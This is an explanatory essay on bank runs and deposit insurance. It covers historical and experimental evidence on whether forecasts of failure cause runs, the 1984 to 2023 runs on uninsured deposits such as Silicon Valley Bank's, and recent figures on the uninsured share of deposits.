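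The table shows how many depositors ran on the bank between 13 and 15 March. Iyer and Puri counted holders of ordinary transaction accounts as running if they withdrew more than 75 percent of their balance. They counted holders of term deposits, which customers leave with the bank for a fixed period, as running if they withdrew any part early.

| Type of account | Depositors | Number who ran | Share who ran |
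|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction, within the insured limit | 10,575 | 266 | 2.5% |
| Transaction, above the limit | 116 | 41 | 35% |
| Term deposit, within the insured limit | 4,271 | 229 | 5.4% |
| Term deposit, above the limit | 303 | 20 | 6.6% |

Transaction-account holders with balances above the insurance limit were about 14 times as likely to run as those below it. Iyer and Puri still found a difference of at least 33 percentage points after controlling for factors such as account age and earlier withdrawals. Being above the limit made little difference for term deposits, which carried a penalty for early withdrawal.

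Part of the gap may be due to the size of the balance rather than the lack of insurance, since people with larger balances have more reason to queue to withdraw them. Even among insured transaction-account holders, those who ran had about 22,900 rupees on average, while those who stayed had about 2,750.

Insured depositors also had reason to fear a bank failure. When an Indian bank was close to failing, the central bank first froze its accounts, usually letting each depositor withdraw only 1,000 rupees (about $25). It then decided whether to close the bank or merge it with another. Insurance claims took a long time, so the guarantee was effectively only partial. Nearly all of the bank's depositors were insured, including most of those who ran.

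The bank survived the run without outside help, but only about 10 percent of those who had withdrawn restored their balances within six months. Depositors who had been with the bank longer, or had borrowed from it, were less likely to run, so insurance was not the only thing that kept depositors from withdrawing.

*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2026) uses daily account records from a US bank that was heading for failure. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from regulators. Regular deposit insurance and a temporary extension of it both reduced withdrawals. As failure approached, the bank offered higher interest on term deposits, and new insured deposits replaced most of the uninsured money that had left. Because their money was protected, insured depositors could ignore even an accurate forecast that the bank would fail.

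Insurance may work less well if a government introduces it during a crisis. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Depositor Behavior in a Banking Crisis?* reports how people from several countries said they would view hypothetical bank accounts after a large competing bank had failed. Their answers suggested that new insurance would only partly prevent runs at such a time. They were not making decisions about real money, but their answers suggest that the American scheme had an advantage in 1934 because it began after the panic was over.

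### How much credit insurance deserves

Deposit insurance explains little of the fall in bank failures. Chung and Richardson calculate that preventing every run in the 1920s would have reduced suspensions by no more than a tenth. Yet average annual failures fell by more than 90 percent between the 1920s and 1934–1941. Runs probably did more damage between 1930 and 1933, but most of the banks that closed in those years were already gone when insurance began.

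The evidence that deposit insurance kept runs rare is stronger than the evidence that it ended them. State insurance schemes cut runs by nearly half in ordinary years even though their funds were weak, and the federal guarantee was more credible. In the mid-1930s there were fewer runs to prevent, because the surviving banks were sounder and held so much cash. But these protections faded. Bank capital fell from 13.2 percent of assets in 1934 to 5.9 percent in 1944. Loans rose from only 16 percent of assets just after the war to 50 percent by the early 1960s, and banks then began to take more risks. In 1982, 42 banks failed, the most since the war, yet the FDIC's fiftieth-anniversary history still described widespread runs as a thing of the past.

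As a rough guess, insurance accounts for less than half of the initial fall in runs, but for most of their continued absence among small depositors by the 1970s. This is uncertain because the evidence that best isolates the effect of insurance comes from other schemes or much later periods. It is even harder to estimate how many banks insurance saved, because that depends on how many of the banks that suffered runs would have survived without a run.

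## Do runs ruin sound banks, or do depositors foresee failures that were coming anyway?

When a bank fails after someone forecasts that it will, depositors' withdrawals may have caused the failure, or the bank may already have lost so much on its loans that it was bound to fail. Deposit insurance can prevent the failure only in the first case. In the second, the bank still fails, and insurance only protects depositors from the loss. Controlling the forecast can't save the bank in the second case either, and it also keeps depositors from learning that their bank is in trouble.

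Economists have argued since the Great Depression about which of these happens more often. Friedman and Schwartz thought that "self-justifying" runs had brought down many solvent banks. Most later researchers put more weight on fundamentals, meaning a bank's real condition (its asset values, losses and capital) rather than what depositors expect each other to do. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) review this research in *Bank Failures* and mostly agree with it.

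Historians disagree even about single cases, such as the Bank of United States, whose failure in December 1930 was the largest bank failure the country had seen. Friedman later said that a run had destroyed a "perfectly good bank". Other historians replied that the bank had grown very fast in the 1920s, lent heavily on real estate in a falling market, lent to insiders and hidden its weakness by fraud. Bank examiners had known about these problems well before the run.

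### Which failures a run can cause

Correia and colleagues use a small model to separate the banks that a run can destroy from those that are safe or would fail anyway. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and 80 in loans, funded by 90 of deposits and 10 of shareholders' capital. It can't sell the loans quickly. If withdrawals exceed its cash, a receiver takes over and collects 20 percent less on the loans than the bank would have.

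| Repaid per dollar lent, if the bank stays open | If nobody runs | If depositors run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Has 84, owes 90, and fails | Fails |
| 0.95 | Has 96, owes 90, and survives | Receiver collects 60.8 to pay the 70 still owed, so the bank fails |
| 1.10 | Has 108, owes 90, and survives | Receiver collects 70.4 to pay the 70 still owed, so running gains nothing |

With deposits *D*, cash *C*, loans *L* and a share *ρ* of the loans' value lost in receivership, the two boundaries are

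solvency threshold = (*D* − *C*)/*L*

liquidity threshold = (*D* − *C*)/((1 − *ρ*)*L*)

The two thresholds here are 0.875 and about 1.09. The bank fails below the lower one whatever depositors do, and above the upper one depositors have no reason to run, even if they expect others to. A forecast can cause a failure only between the two, and full insurance prevents those failures and no others.

The gap between the thresholds depends on how much value receivership destroys. If it destroyed none, no run could ruin a solvent bank. Capital lowers both thresholds. With 20 of capital and 80 of deposits, they fall to 0.75 and 0.94, and a run could no longer ruin the bank whose loans repay 0.95.

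### Evidence from failed banks

If runs were chance shifts from a good equilibrium to a bad one, they should happen at random. The economist Gary Gorton tested this in 1988 with national data from the National Banking Era, which ran from 1863 to the founding of the Federal Reserve. He argued that the panics of that period were predictable reactions to bad economic news, which made depositors think banks had become riskier. This is good evidence about what sets off panics, but national data cannot show whether the individual banks that closed were sound.

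In a 1997 study of the June 1932 Chicago panic, Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that depositors ran on solvent and insolvent banks alike, but that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. In 2003 they extended the work to the whole Depression, estimating each bank's risk of failure from its own accounts and from local, regional and national economic conditions. According to *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014), these fundamentals explained the failures of late 1930, mid-1931 and late 1931 well, but could not explain a sharp rise in the risk of failure in early 1933.

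The unexplained part is only a rough measure of panic. It may include weaknesses that did not appear in the banks' accounts. The explained part may also include some effects of panic, since banks that sold assets to meet withdrawals pushed down prices and made other banks' accounts look worse. Still, the exception is an important problem for the view that fundamentals explain everything, because the crisis of early 1933 led to the national bank holiday and then to deposit insurance.

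The largest study is *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, including more than 5,000 that failed. Its data for the years before 1935 come from federally chartered banks, called national banks. Failing banks typically spent years losing money and capital and relying increasingly on expensive borrowing. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Correia, Luck and Verner tested how well such signs predict failure. Given one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, their model rated the failing bank as riskier 86 percent of the time before federal deposit insurance, and 90 to 95 percent of the time from 1959 on.

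Runs often came just before these failures. Before deposit insurance, the average failing bank lost 14 percent of its deposits between its last financial report and its closure, compared with about 2 percent since. But banks that failed after losing more than 7.5 percent of their deposits had been just as weak as those that failed without such an outflow, so the runs were not causing healthier banks to fail.

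A weak bank may still be solvent, so Correia and colleagues also looked at what receivers later collected. On average, the assets of failed national banks brought in 75 cents for every dollar owed to creditors. At banks with large outflows the average was 72 cents, and only 12 percent of these banks yielded enough to repay their creditors in full.

Correia and colleagues estimated how many failures a run could have caused by counting the banks that had both a large deposit outflow and enough assets to have been solvent without the failure. If receivership destroyed no value, only banks that could repay everyone in full would count, and these made up 8 percent of failures. If receivership destroyed 20 percent of a bank's value, banks that repaid roughly 80 cents on the dollar would also count, and the share rises to 22 percent. They call both assumptions extreme.

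Federal examiners also rarely blamed runs, naming a run or a shortage of cash as the cause of fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 national bank failures, though their records for the Depression are incomplete. That share may be too low, since Chung and Richardson put it at about 9 percent for states without insurance in the 1920s.

The 8 to 22 percent range is probably also too low for the worst years of the Depression. It leaves out state-chartered banks, and national banks had only about 45 percent of the market by the 1930s. It also takes each bank's losses as given, although some came from falling asset prices that runs on other banks had made worse. A bank that was already insolvent when its own depositors ran may therefore have become insolvent partly because of panic elsewhere. Correia and colleagues themselves find more failures at the height of the Depression than one would predict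 from the banks' earlier accounts.

### Runs that banks survived

Studies of failed banks leave out the runs that banks survived. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles for reports of bank runs. They found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Fewer than half of these runs ended in failure.

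Whether a bank survived a run depended heavily on its condition. Among the weakest tenth of national banks, 59 percent of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after one. Some survivors paid everyone who asked, while others got new capital from their owners or loans from other banks. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank suspended payments for a time, and an examination often then showed depositors that it was sound.

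Suspension can shrink the range in which a run is fatal. Suppose the bank in the earlier example can close temporarily and prove its solvency at a cost of 5 percent of its loans' value, instead of losing 20 percent in receivership. It then survives a run if its loans would repay at least 0.92 per dollar, so the dangerous range narrows from between 0.875 and 1.09 to between 0.875 and 0.92.

The closest real cases to Merton's parable are 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion rather than to the bank's condition or the economy. About 11 percent of these banks, or roughly six, failed, and Correia and colleagues report that those six or so were weak or fraudulent. The sample is small, and hindsight may have affected it, since a newspaper could more easily call a rumour groundless once the bank had survived and might look harder for fraud once it had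 failed. But the result makes it hard to believe that false rumours often destroyed flourishing banks.

Banks that survived a run still shrank their lending and deposits by about 7 percent of their previous assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years. It was much larger at weak banks and too small to distinguish from zero at strong ones. Insurance can therefore be useful even at a bank that would have survived a run, because making the forecast of a run false also prevents any contraction the run would have caused.

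### What a run adds to a bank's weakness

A run can also matter at a bank that was going to fail anyway. An insolvent bank can stay open for years as long as its depositors don't ask for their money, so a run may decide when it closes. The run can increase losses if it forces the bank to abandon borrowers or sell assets in a hurry. But it can also limit them, because a failing bank that stays open may go on making bad loans. Some economists think that the threat of a run disciplines bankers, and that this is a reason to let depositors withdraw on demand.

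The predictability of failures suggests that many depositors were slow to run. Anyone could have seen much of the danger in published financial statements, and if depositors had acted on it at once, the banks would have closed soon after the first bad report. Correia and colleagues call such depositors "sleepy". A public forecast can prompt them to act, hastening the failure it predicts. For example, if an analyst announces in March that a bank is insolvent, depositors might withdraw their money and the bank might close in April instead of the following year. Biggs's test is whether the outcome would have been different had people believed something else. By that test, the forecast caused only the timing of the failure, because the bank would have failed the following year anyway.

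A run may decide whether a weak but solvent bank fails. In 2005, Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner published a model showing how a bank's condition and its depositors' fear can act together. They drop the assumption that all depositors know exactly how healthy the bank is. Instead, each depositor gets a slightly wrong private estimate and has to guess what the others have seen.

This small change can leave only one equilibrium. Depositors with very bad estimates withdraw whatever they expect others to do. Someone with a slightly better estimate realizes that others may have seen worse ones and will withdraw, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning spreads to people with still better estimates. At the other end, depositors who think the bank is extremely strong stay, which reassures those with slightly worse estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of bank health, below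 which people run and above which they stay. (The formal proof is more complicated, because depositors' incentives to run do not always strengthen as more people withdraw.)

The 100-depositor game, in which withdrawing pays 1.33 until the money runs short, can be used to find such a threshold. Let *R* be the return on the bank's investments, which was previously fixed at 2. If the private errors are very small, a depositor exactly at the threshold has no idea whether the others are more or less optimistic. To this depositor, every number of withdrawals from 0 to 100 is about equally likely. Averaging the payoffs over all of them gives

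expected payoff from withdrawing = 1 + ln 1.33 ≈ 1.29

expected payoff from waiting = *R*(1 + 0.33 ln(0.33/1.33)) ≈ 0.54*R*

The two are equal when *R* is about 2.4, so everyone runs if the investments return less than that and stays if they return more. At a return of 2, depositors run even though they would all have been paid well if they had all waited. If withdrawing pays 1.54 instead, the threshold rises to about 3.3. A deposit that pays more on early withdrawal therefore exposes the bank to runs at higher investment returns.

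These runs are panics, because the bank would have survived if people had stayed, but they happen only when its fundamentals are poor enough. Evidence that runs usually strike weak banks therefore cannot show whether panic or fundamentals caused the failures. The amounts receivers collected on the failed banks' assets are more informative, since a bank ruined only by panic should have had better assets. They suggest that most of the national banks that failed after runs were already insolvent, though a minority fit Goldstein and Pauzner's description. Their theory also has trouble explaining the sleepy depositors, because people who closely watched their estimates of the bank's fundamentals would have run much earlier.

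In this model, a forecast matters most for a bank near the threshold, where a slightly more pessimistic estimate can lead all the depositors to withdraw. The single equilibrium also depends on depositors relying mostly on private information. A public forecast has two roles, which Arifovic and Jiang trace to work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Depositors learn from it about the bank's condition, and they also use it as a shared basis for guessing what the others will do. If they trust the forecast much more than their own estimates, there may be two equilibria again.

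### Forecasts that everyone knew were random

Historical data can't separate these two roles, because people who predict runs usually know something about the bank. Arifovic and Jiang separated them in a laboratory by using forecasts that contained no information. In each session, ten people played the deposit game for 50 paid rounds, and investments always doubled. Before each round, everyone saw the same forecast that either many or few people would withdraw. Participants were told in the instructions that a random process generated the forecasts and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen.

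The experiment had three versions, each run in six sessions. The versions differed in how much the bank paid depositors who withdrew, and therefore in the tipping point.

| Payment for withdrawing | Withdrawals at which the two choices pay about the same | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.54 | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
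| 1.82 | 1 of 10 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

In all three versions, both "everybody will withdraw" and "nobody will withdraw" would be correct if people believed them. But whatever the forecast, people nearly always waited when the payment was 1.11 and nearly always withdrew when it was 1.82. The forecast mattered much only in the middle version, where four of the six groups followed it throughout, switching between runs and calm as it changed. The other two followed it for the first 20 to 26 rounds and then ran in every round. Groups in an earlier experiment without forecasts were also least predictable at intermediate settings. Arifovic and Jiang conclude that people look to a forecast when they are unsure what others will do.

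The design made participants more likely to follow the forecast. In six practice rounds, the computer supplied withdrawals that made each forecast come true, so participants had seen accurate forecasts before they played for money. The stakes were also small. In a run, each person earned about ten cents less per round than if everyone had waited, and they began the next round with a full deposit.

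Arifovic and colleagues then ran a larger version of the game with 1,246 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Some played in groups of 10 and others in groups of 78 to 90. The forecasts were again random, and participants again had practice rounds in which computer players mostly followed the forecasts. In some sessions, each forecast was equally likely to be high or low. In others, it was persistent, with an 80 percent chance of repeating the previous one, as in the 2014 experiment.

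| Payment for withdrawing | Type of forecast | How groups of 10 ended up | How groups of 78 to 90 ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | Equally likely to be high or low | 3 running, 2 following the forecast, 1 waiting | 4 running |
| 1.54 | Persistent | 2 running, 4 waiting | 4 running |
| 1.33 | Persistent | 6 waiting | 4 waiting |

No large group settled on following the forecast. One group of 84 mostly followed the first three announcements, but when the forecast changed again in round 39, too few people went back to waiting, and the group ended in a permanent run. The other large groups in the riskier game began running almost at once. With a payment of 1.33, waiting paid better unless at least half the group withdrew, and every group settled on waiting regardless of its size.

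The small groups also cast doubt on the earlier result. In 2014, four of six groups with a payment of 1.54 and persistent forecasts had followed the forecast. This time, none of six did so by the end. With so few groups per version, the difference could be partly chance, but it suggests that a random forecast's influence is unreliable even among ten people.

Standard theory doesn't predict that group size should matter. Perhaps it did because a person in a group of ten can noticeably change the result by switching to waiting and may encourage others to do the same, whereas one person among 80 can't. People may also be less sure what a large group will do. In the riskier game, large and small groups began with similar shares of people withdrawing, but between the first and second paid rounds, 18 percent of people in large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10 percent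 in small groups.

These experiments suggest that a forecast can sway people only when there is a second equilibrium and they are unsure enough about each other to use the forecast. Random forecasts of a run didn't start one when waiting was fairly safe, and random forecasts of calm didn't stop one when waiting was risky and the group was large. This supports the case for insurance, since a guarantee that makes waiting much safer may work even if a run remains possible in theory. The results are less encouraging for authorities who hope to calm a large, frightened crowd with words alone.

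Goldstein and Pauzner's approach predicts these results only moderately well. The calculation above implies that people should run when withdrawing pays 1.33 and the investments return 2, but all ten groups in that version settled on waiting. The experiment does not test the theory directly, because participants knew the payoffs exactly. They could also learn over many rounds that waiting worked, whereas depositors in a real run may get only one chance.

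These experiments do not show how people would react to a forecaster they believed to be well informed. Participants knew the bank's condition and that the forecast revealed nothing about it, so they had no reason to think that withdrawing early would save them from a bank in trouble. A forecaster with a good record gives people that reason, and each of them can also expect the others to take the forecast seriously. Such a forecast would probably influence large groups more than a random one did. Measuring how much more would require a forecaster who knew something about the bank, and participants who had seen how often that forecaster was right.

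## Why did runs return among deposits above the insured limit?

Federal deposit insurance gives people a reason to leave their money in a troubled bank, but only up to the insured limit. At the end of 2022, more than 99 percent of American deposit accounts were below that limit of $250,000, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). But the few larger accounts held about $7.7 trillion above the limit. Owners of these uninsured deposits have much the same reason to act on a forecast that their bank will fail as any depositor had in 1932.

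Deposits above the insured limit typically belong to businesses, nonprofits and wealthy people, as Michelle Clark Neely (2026) notes in *Banking Analytics*. A company with $10 million could insure all of it by spreading it over 40 banks, but paying wages and suppliers from 40 accounts would be a nuisance. Many companies therefore keep far more than the limit in one bank. If that bank closes, even a short delay in recovering the money can cause a company to miss payroll.

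### How many uninsured depositors it takes

Suppose an insurer in the 100-depositor game guarantees 2 to some depositors and nothing to the others, and let *u* be the share who are uninsured. The insured always wait, so at most 100*u* people run. Withdrawing pays better than waiting only if more than about 50 people withdraw, so the bad equilibrium, a run by the uninsured, exists only when *u* exceeds about one half.

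The table gives the payoffs if every uninsured depositor withdraws. Anyone who waits gets an equal share of what the bank has left, and the insurer tops up insured depositors' payoffs to 2.

| Uninsured depositors | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff to an uninsured person who waits | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.33 | 1.56 | No run in equilibrium |
| 60 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 39.6 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 49.5 |
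| 94 | 1.06 | 0 | 12.0 |

A forecast that all uninsured depositors will withdraw can come true when there are 60 of them, but not when there are 40, because with 40 each does better by waiting. If the 60 do run, they leave the insurer to pay for most of the losses, even though no insured depositor has withdrawn anything.

The threshold of one half depends on an assumption that flatters the bank, which is that it can sell its investments early for everything it paid. Suppose instead that each unit fetches only *s* in a hurry, but returns *R* if the bank can wait. Then

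tipping point = (100*R* − 133)/(1.33(*R*/*s* − 1))

| Price in a hurry (*s*) | Tipping point if investments return 2 | Tipping point if they return 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 41 | 19 |
| 0.80 | 34 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 6 |

A bank that must accept 80 cents on the dollar is vulnerable to a run once about a third of its deposits are uninsured. If its investments will also return only 1.5, that threshold falls to about 15 percent.

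Holding more cash lets a bank safely have a larger share of uninsured deposits. The bank in Correia and colleagues' example had 20 in cash and 90 in deposits, so if no more than 22 percent of its deposits were uninsured, it could repay them all from cash. The safe share for a real bank therefore depends on how much cash it holds, how much it can borrow and what its assets would sell for during a run.

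### Continental Illinois and Washington Mutual

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank then among the ten largest in the country, suffered a huge run in May 1984. Illinois law restricted branches, so the bank had few small savers and raised most of its money from companies, other banks and foreign investors. Deposit insurance was then capped at $100,000 and covered only about a tenth of the bank's deposits. The bank had also bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982 after reckless lending to oil and gas companies.

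On 8 May, a rumour spread abroad that Continental was about to go bankrupt. The bank denied it, but large depositors withdrew roughly $10 billion in about ten days, close to 30 percent of the total. They moved the money electronically, so the run was hardly visible from the street. On 17 May, federal agencies promised to protect all the bank's depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount, and arranged $2 billion of new capital. Some depositors kept leaving anyway, and in July the government took over most of the bank. The bank did have bad loans, and the rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

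Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, had many more ordinary households among its customers. It had made a large number of home loans, and by 2008 many borrowers could not repay them. Its depositors had also seen some uninsured customers of IndyMac, a California lender, lose money that July. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days, about 9 percent of its deposits. Regulators closed it on 25 September and sold it to JPMorgan Chase, which took on all the deposits, including the uninsured ones.

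Continental lost about three times as large a share of its deposits as the other bank in roughly the same number of days. The game predicts such a difference in speed, although the two banks differed in many ways besides insurance.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture-capital funds that invested in them. It almost quadrupled in size between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, funding nearly all of that growth with uninsured deposits. By the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets and $191 billion in deposits, and 94 percent of its domestic deposits were uninsured. The FDIC says that banks like this were in effect operating without deposit insurance.

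Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into bonds that would not mature for years. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. A bank that holds such a bond to maturity still gets its money back, so the loss is only on paper unless the bank has to sell early. At the end of 2022, the paper losses on Silicon Valley Bank's securities equaled 104 percent of its tier 1 capital, the main regulatory measure of shareholders' money in a bank.

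In a review of its supervision of the bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It said that managers had failed to control basic interest-rate and liquidity risks and that the board had failed to hold them to account. It also blamed supervisors for being slow to appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and for not doing enough about those they found.

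The end took less than two days:

- On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold more than $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Silvergate, a smaller bank serving the cryptocurrency industry, announced the same day that it would wind itself down.
- On Thursday 9 March, private investors warned about Silicon Valley Bank on social media, and some posts told depositors to get out. Depositors withdrew $42 billion by the end of the day, or 22 percent of the year-end total.
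- On Friday 10 March, California's regulator closed the bank in the morning. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later told a Senate committee that depositors had been due to take out another $100 billion that day.

The warnings were partly accurate descriptions of the bank and partly forecasts that helped cause the run they predicted. If the bank had sold all its securities, the losses would have wiped out its capital, so anyone who expected a full run was right to fear for money above the limit. If depositors had stayed and kept accepting less interest than other banks offered, the bank could have held its bonds until they matured and might have survived, though it would have earned little on them in the meantime.

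By Biggs's test, the warnings and the withdrawals they provoked clearly caused the bank to fail on that Friday, but it is much less certain that they caused it to fail at all. The bank was looking for capital because it was already in trouble, and investors would have been hard to persuade once they had looked at the bonds.

### Signature and First Republic

The failure of Signature Bank, in New York, is more likely to have depended on panic. Its paper losses were about 32 percent of its tier 1 capital, far below Silicon Valley Bank's 104 percent, but almost 90 percent of its $89 billion in deposits were uninsured. Like Silvergate, it had many customers in the cryptocurrency industry and had been losing deposits since 2022.

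On the morning of 10 March, the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors would get part of their money soon, and that repayment of the rest would depend on what the receivership could recover. Signature's depositors could easily imagine their own bank failing, and they now knew what would happen to them if it did. They withdrew 20 percent of the bank's deposits within hours, and New York's regulator closed it that Sunday. The FDIC itself says that its announcement about Silicon Valley Bank triggered Signature's failure.

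First Republic, a San Francisco bank, lasted seven weeks longer. About two-thirds of its deposits were uninsured, and its many low-interest mortgages to wealthy households had lost value as rates rose. On 16 March, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it as a public show of confidence. On 24 April, it disclosed that its other depositors had withdrawn about $102 billion during the first quarter, most of it after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its share price collapsed. Regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase, which took on all the deposits, including the uninsured ones.

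| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Approximate share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | About $10 billion | Ten days in May 1984 | 30% |
| Washington Mutual | $16.7 billion | Ten days in September 2008 | 9% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | $42 billion | One day in March 2023 | 22% |
| Signature | About $18 billion | A few hours in March 2023 | 20% |
| First Republic | About $102 billion | First quarter of 2023, mostly March | 58% |

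Before deposit insurance existed, failing banks lost an average of 14 percent of their deposits in the run-up to closure. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank each lost a larger share in one day.

### Who ran, and why it was so fast

A few depositors can cause a run if each has enough money. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential data on payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered a run in March 2023, only two of which failed that month. They found that a small number of large depositors drove the outflows. The banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing and by paying higher interest on deposits. They did not sell many securities, which would have turned paper losses into real ones.

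These 22 banks tended to be weak, consistent with the historical evidence. But many banks with equally poor finances had no run, and those that did were disproportionately publicly traded. Cipriani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that coordination also mattered. A falling share price can serve as a public forecast, even if nobody intends it to.

Jiang, Matvos and colleagues estimated in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (2023) that the rise in interest rates had made American banks' assets worth about $2.2 trillion less than their accounts implied. Silicon Valley Bank stood out more for its funding than for its losses. About a tenth of banks had larger losses, but only about 1 percent relied more on uninsured money. They calculated that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn, nearly 190 banks would have had too little left to repay even their insured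 depositors in full. The calculation doesn't measure how likely such a run was.

Social media probably helped to spread the alarm, but its separate effect is hard to measure. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their share value during it, even after allowing for paper losses and uninsured deposits. The link was stronger at banks with more of both. Share prices also fell within minutes or hours of negative posts, especially when the writers belonged to the start-up community and were therefore likely to be depositors. However, these results concern share prices and do not directly measure withdrawals. People also post more about banks that are in the news because of real problems, and those problems could themselves lower share prices.

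The FDIC suggests that Silicon Valley Bank's customers were unusually easy to alarm at the same time because many belonged to overlapping online communities. Many also took advice from the same investors. If a venture-capital fund tells thirty start-ups to move their money, each start-up no longer has to guess what the others will do.

Phones and online banking let depositors act on such advice at once, including at night and at weekends. But technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Continental's depositors withdrew almost a third of its deposits in ten days in 1984, before smartphones existed. Large depositors could already send money by wire then, and they had strong reason to. The bigger change by 2023 was probably that some banks got nearly all of their funds from this kind of depositor.

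Researchers would learn more from records of what each kind of depositor did. Graham (2026), in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, calls the agency's recent analysis of the 2023 withdrawals informative, but argues that it does not show whether regulators make correct assumptions about brokered deposits, which middlemen place with banks for customers.

### The systemic risk exception

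On Sunday 12 March 2023, the government promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, however large their deposits. Congress had deliberately made such promises difficult, so the government had to use an exception in the law.

Until the early 1990s, the FDIC generally protected uninsured depositors when a bank failed. After Continental, the official who supervised national banks told Congress that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail in a way that cost depositors money, and the phrase "too big to fail" became popular. An act that took effect in 1992 introduced the Least Cost Test, which requires the FDIC to deal with each failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, counting only the costs of that bank. The FDIC may not pay uninsured depositors in full if doing so would cost the fund more, even if refusing might frighten depositors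 at other banks.

The systemic risk exception lets the government consider those other banks. The Treasury secretary can invoke it on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, after consulting the president. The government first used it in 2008, for several large institutions and for a programme that temporarily insured, without limit, business and other accounts that paid no interest. The FDIC thinks this probably helped keep uninsured depositors from running in the years that followed. Later laws require Congress to approve any guarantee that is widely available to banks, so in March 2023 the agencies could protect the customers of two failed banks much more easily than they could reassure customers of other banks.

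When officials invoke an exception after a bank has failed, depositors at other banks have to guess whether they would get the same treatment. Suppose that 75 of the 100 depositors in the game are uninsured and each expects the others to run. Withdrawing pays 1.33. Waiting pays 2 if the government steps in and 0.02 if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if a depositor thinks the chance of a rescue is above about 66 percent. Uninsured depositors who considered a rescue about as likely as not would therefore still run.

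Officials' statements made that guess hard. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said on 21 March that the government could take similar action if runs on smaller banks threatened to spread. The next day she told senators that she had not considered a blanket guarantee of all deposits. First Republic's depositors had already withdrawn tens of billions of dollars after officials announced the exception for the other two banks, so they evidently did not regard the exception as insurance.

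Some depositors seem to have expected more help for big banks than for small ones. In the week ending 15 March, the 25 largest domestic banks gained $120.2 billion in deposits, while smaller ones lost $184.6 billion. Depositors may also simply have believed that large banks were safer. Because the week includes days before and after the announcement, the figures cannot show how much the announcement changed depositors' minds.

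The Federal Reserve took a different approach on the same Sunday, creating the Bank Term Funding Program to offer banks loans equal to the full face value of their eligible bonds, even if the bonds would have sold for much less. In the game, this is like raising the price of assets sold in a hurry from 0.80 to 1, which moves the tipping point from 34 withdrawals to 50. Such lending can save a bank with a moderate share of uninsured deposits, but it would not rule out a run on a bank where 94 percent of depositors were uninsured.

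### The uninsured share since 2021

The uninsured share of American deposits peaked at 46.6 percent in 2021, the highest since 1949. Households and businesses had received large government payments during the pandemic, and much of that money ended up in big accounts. The share then fell, partly because the bank runs of 2023 made depositors more careful, but it has been rising since mid-2024.

The latest figures imply that about 43 percent of deposits are uninsured. According to FDIC data summarized in Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*, the insurance fund held $163.5 billion at the end of September 2026. That was 1.50 percent of insured deposits, so insured deposits were about $10.9 trillion. All domestic deposits were about $19.1 trillion, an estimate based on the $18.1 trillion that the FDIC reported a year earlier and the growth it has announced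 each quarter since.

| Date | All insured institutions | Commercial banks only |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | | 43.3% |
| Peak in 2021 | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Mid-2024 | | 40.7% |
| End of 2025 | About 42% | 43.3% |
| September 2026 | About 43% | |

(The figures for commercial banks are Michelle Clark Neely's. The "about" figures for all institutions come from subtracting estimated insured deposits from domestic deposits; the insured total for the end of 2025 is from FRED's *Estimated Insured Deposits* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.)

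Uninsured deposits have also accounted for the recent growth. In the second quarter of 2026, they rose by $317.4 billion while total domestic deposits rose by only $142.7 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *Quarterly Banking Profile*, 2026), so insured deposits must have fallen.

Banks differ widely from this average. Among the largest 1 percent of banks, the share with more than half of their domestic deposits uninsured rose from 13 percent at the end of 2009 to 40 percent at the end of 2022. It is a coincidence that half is also the threshold in the simplest version of the game, and many of these banks have enough cash and varied enough customers to be much safer than Silicon Valley Bank was.

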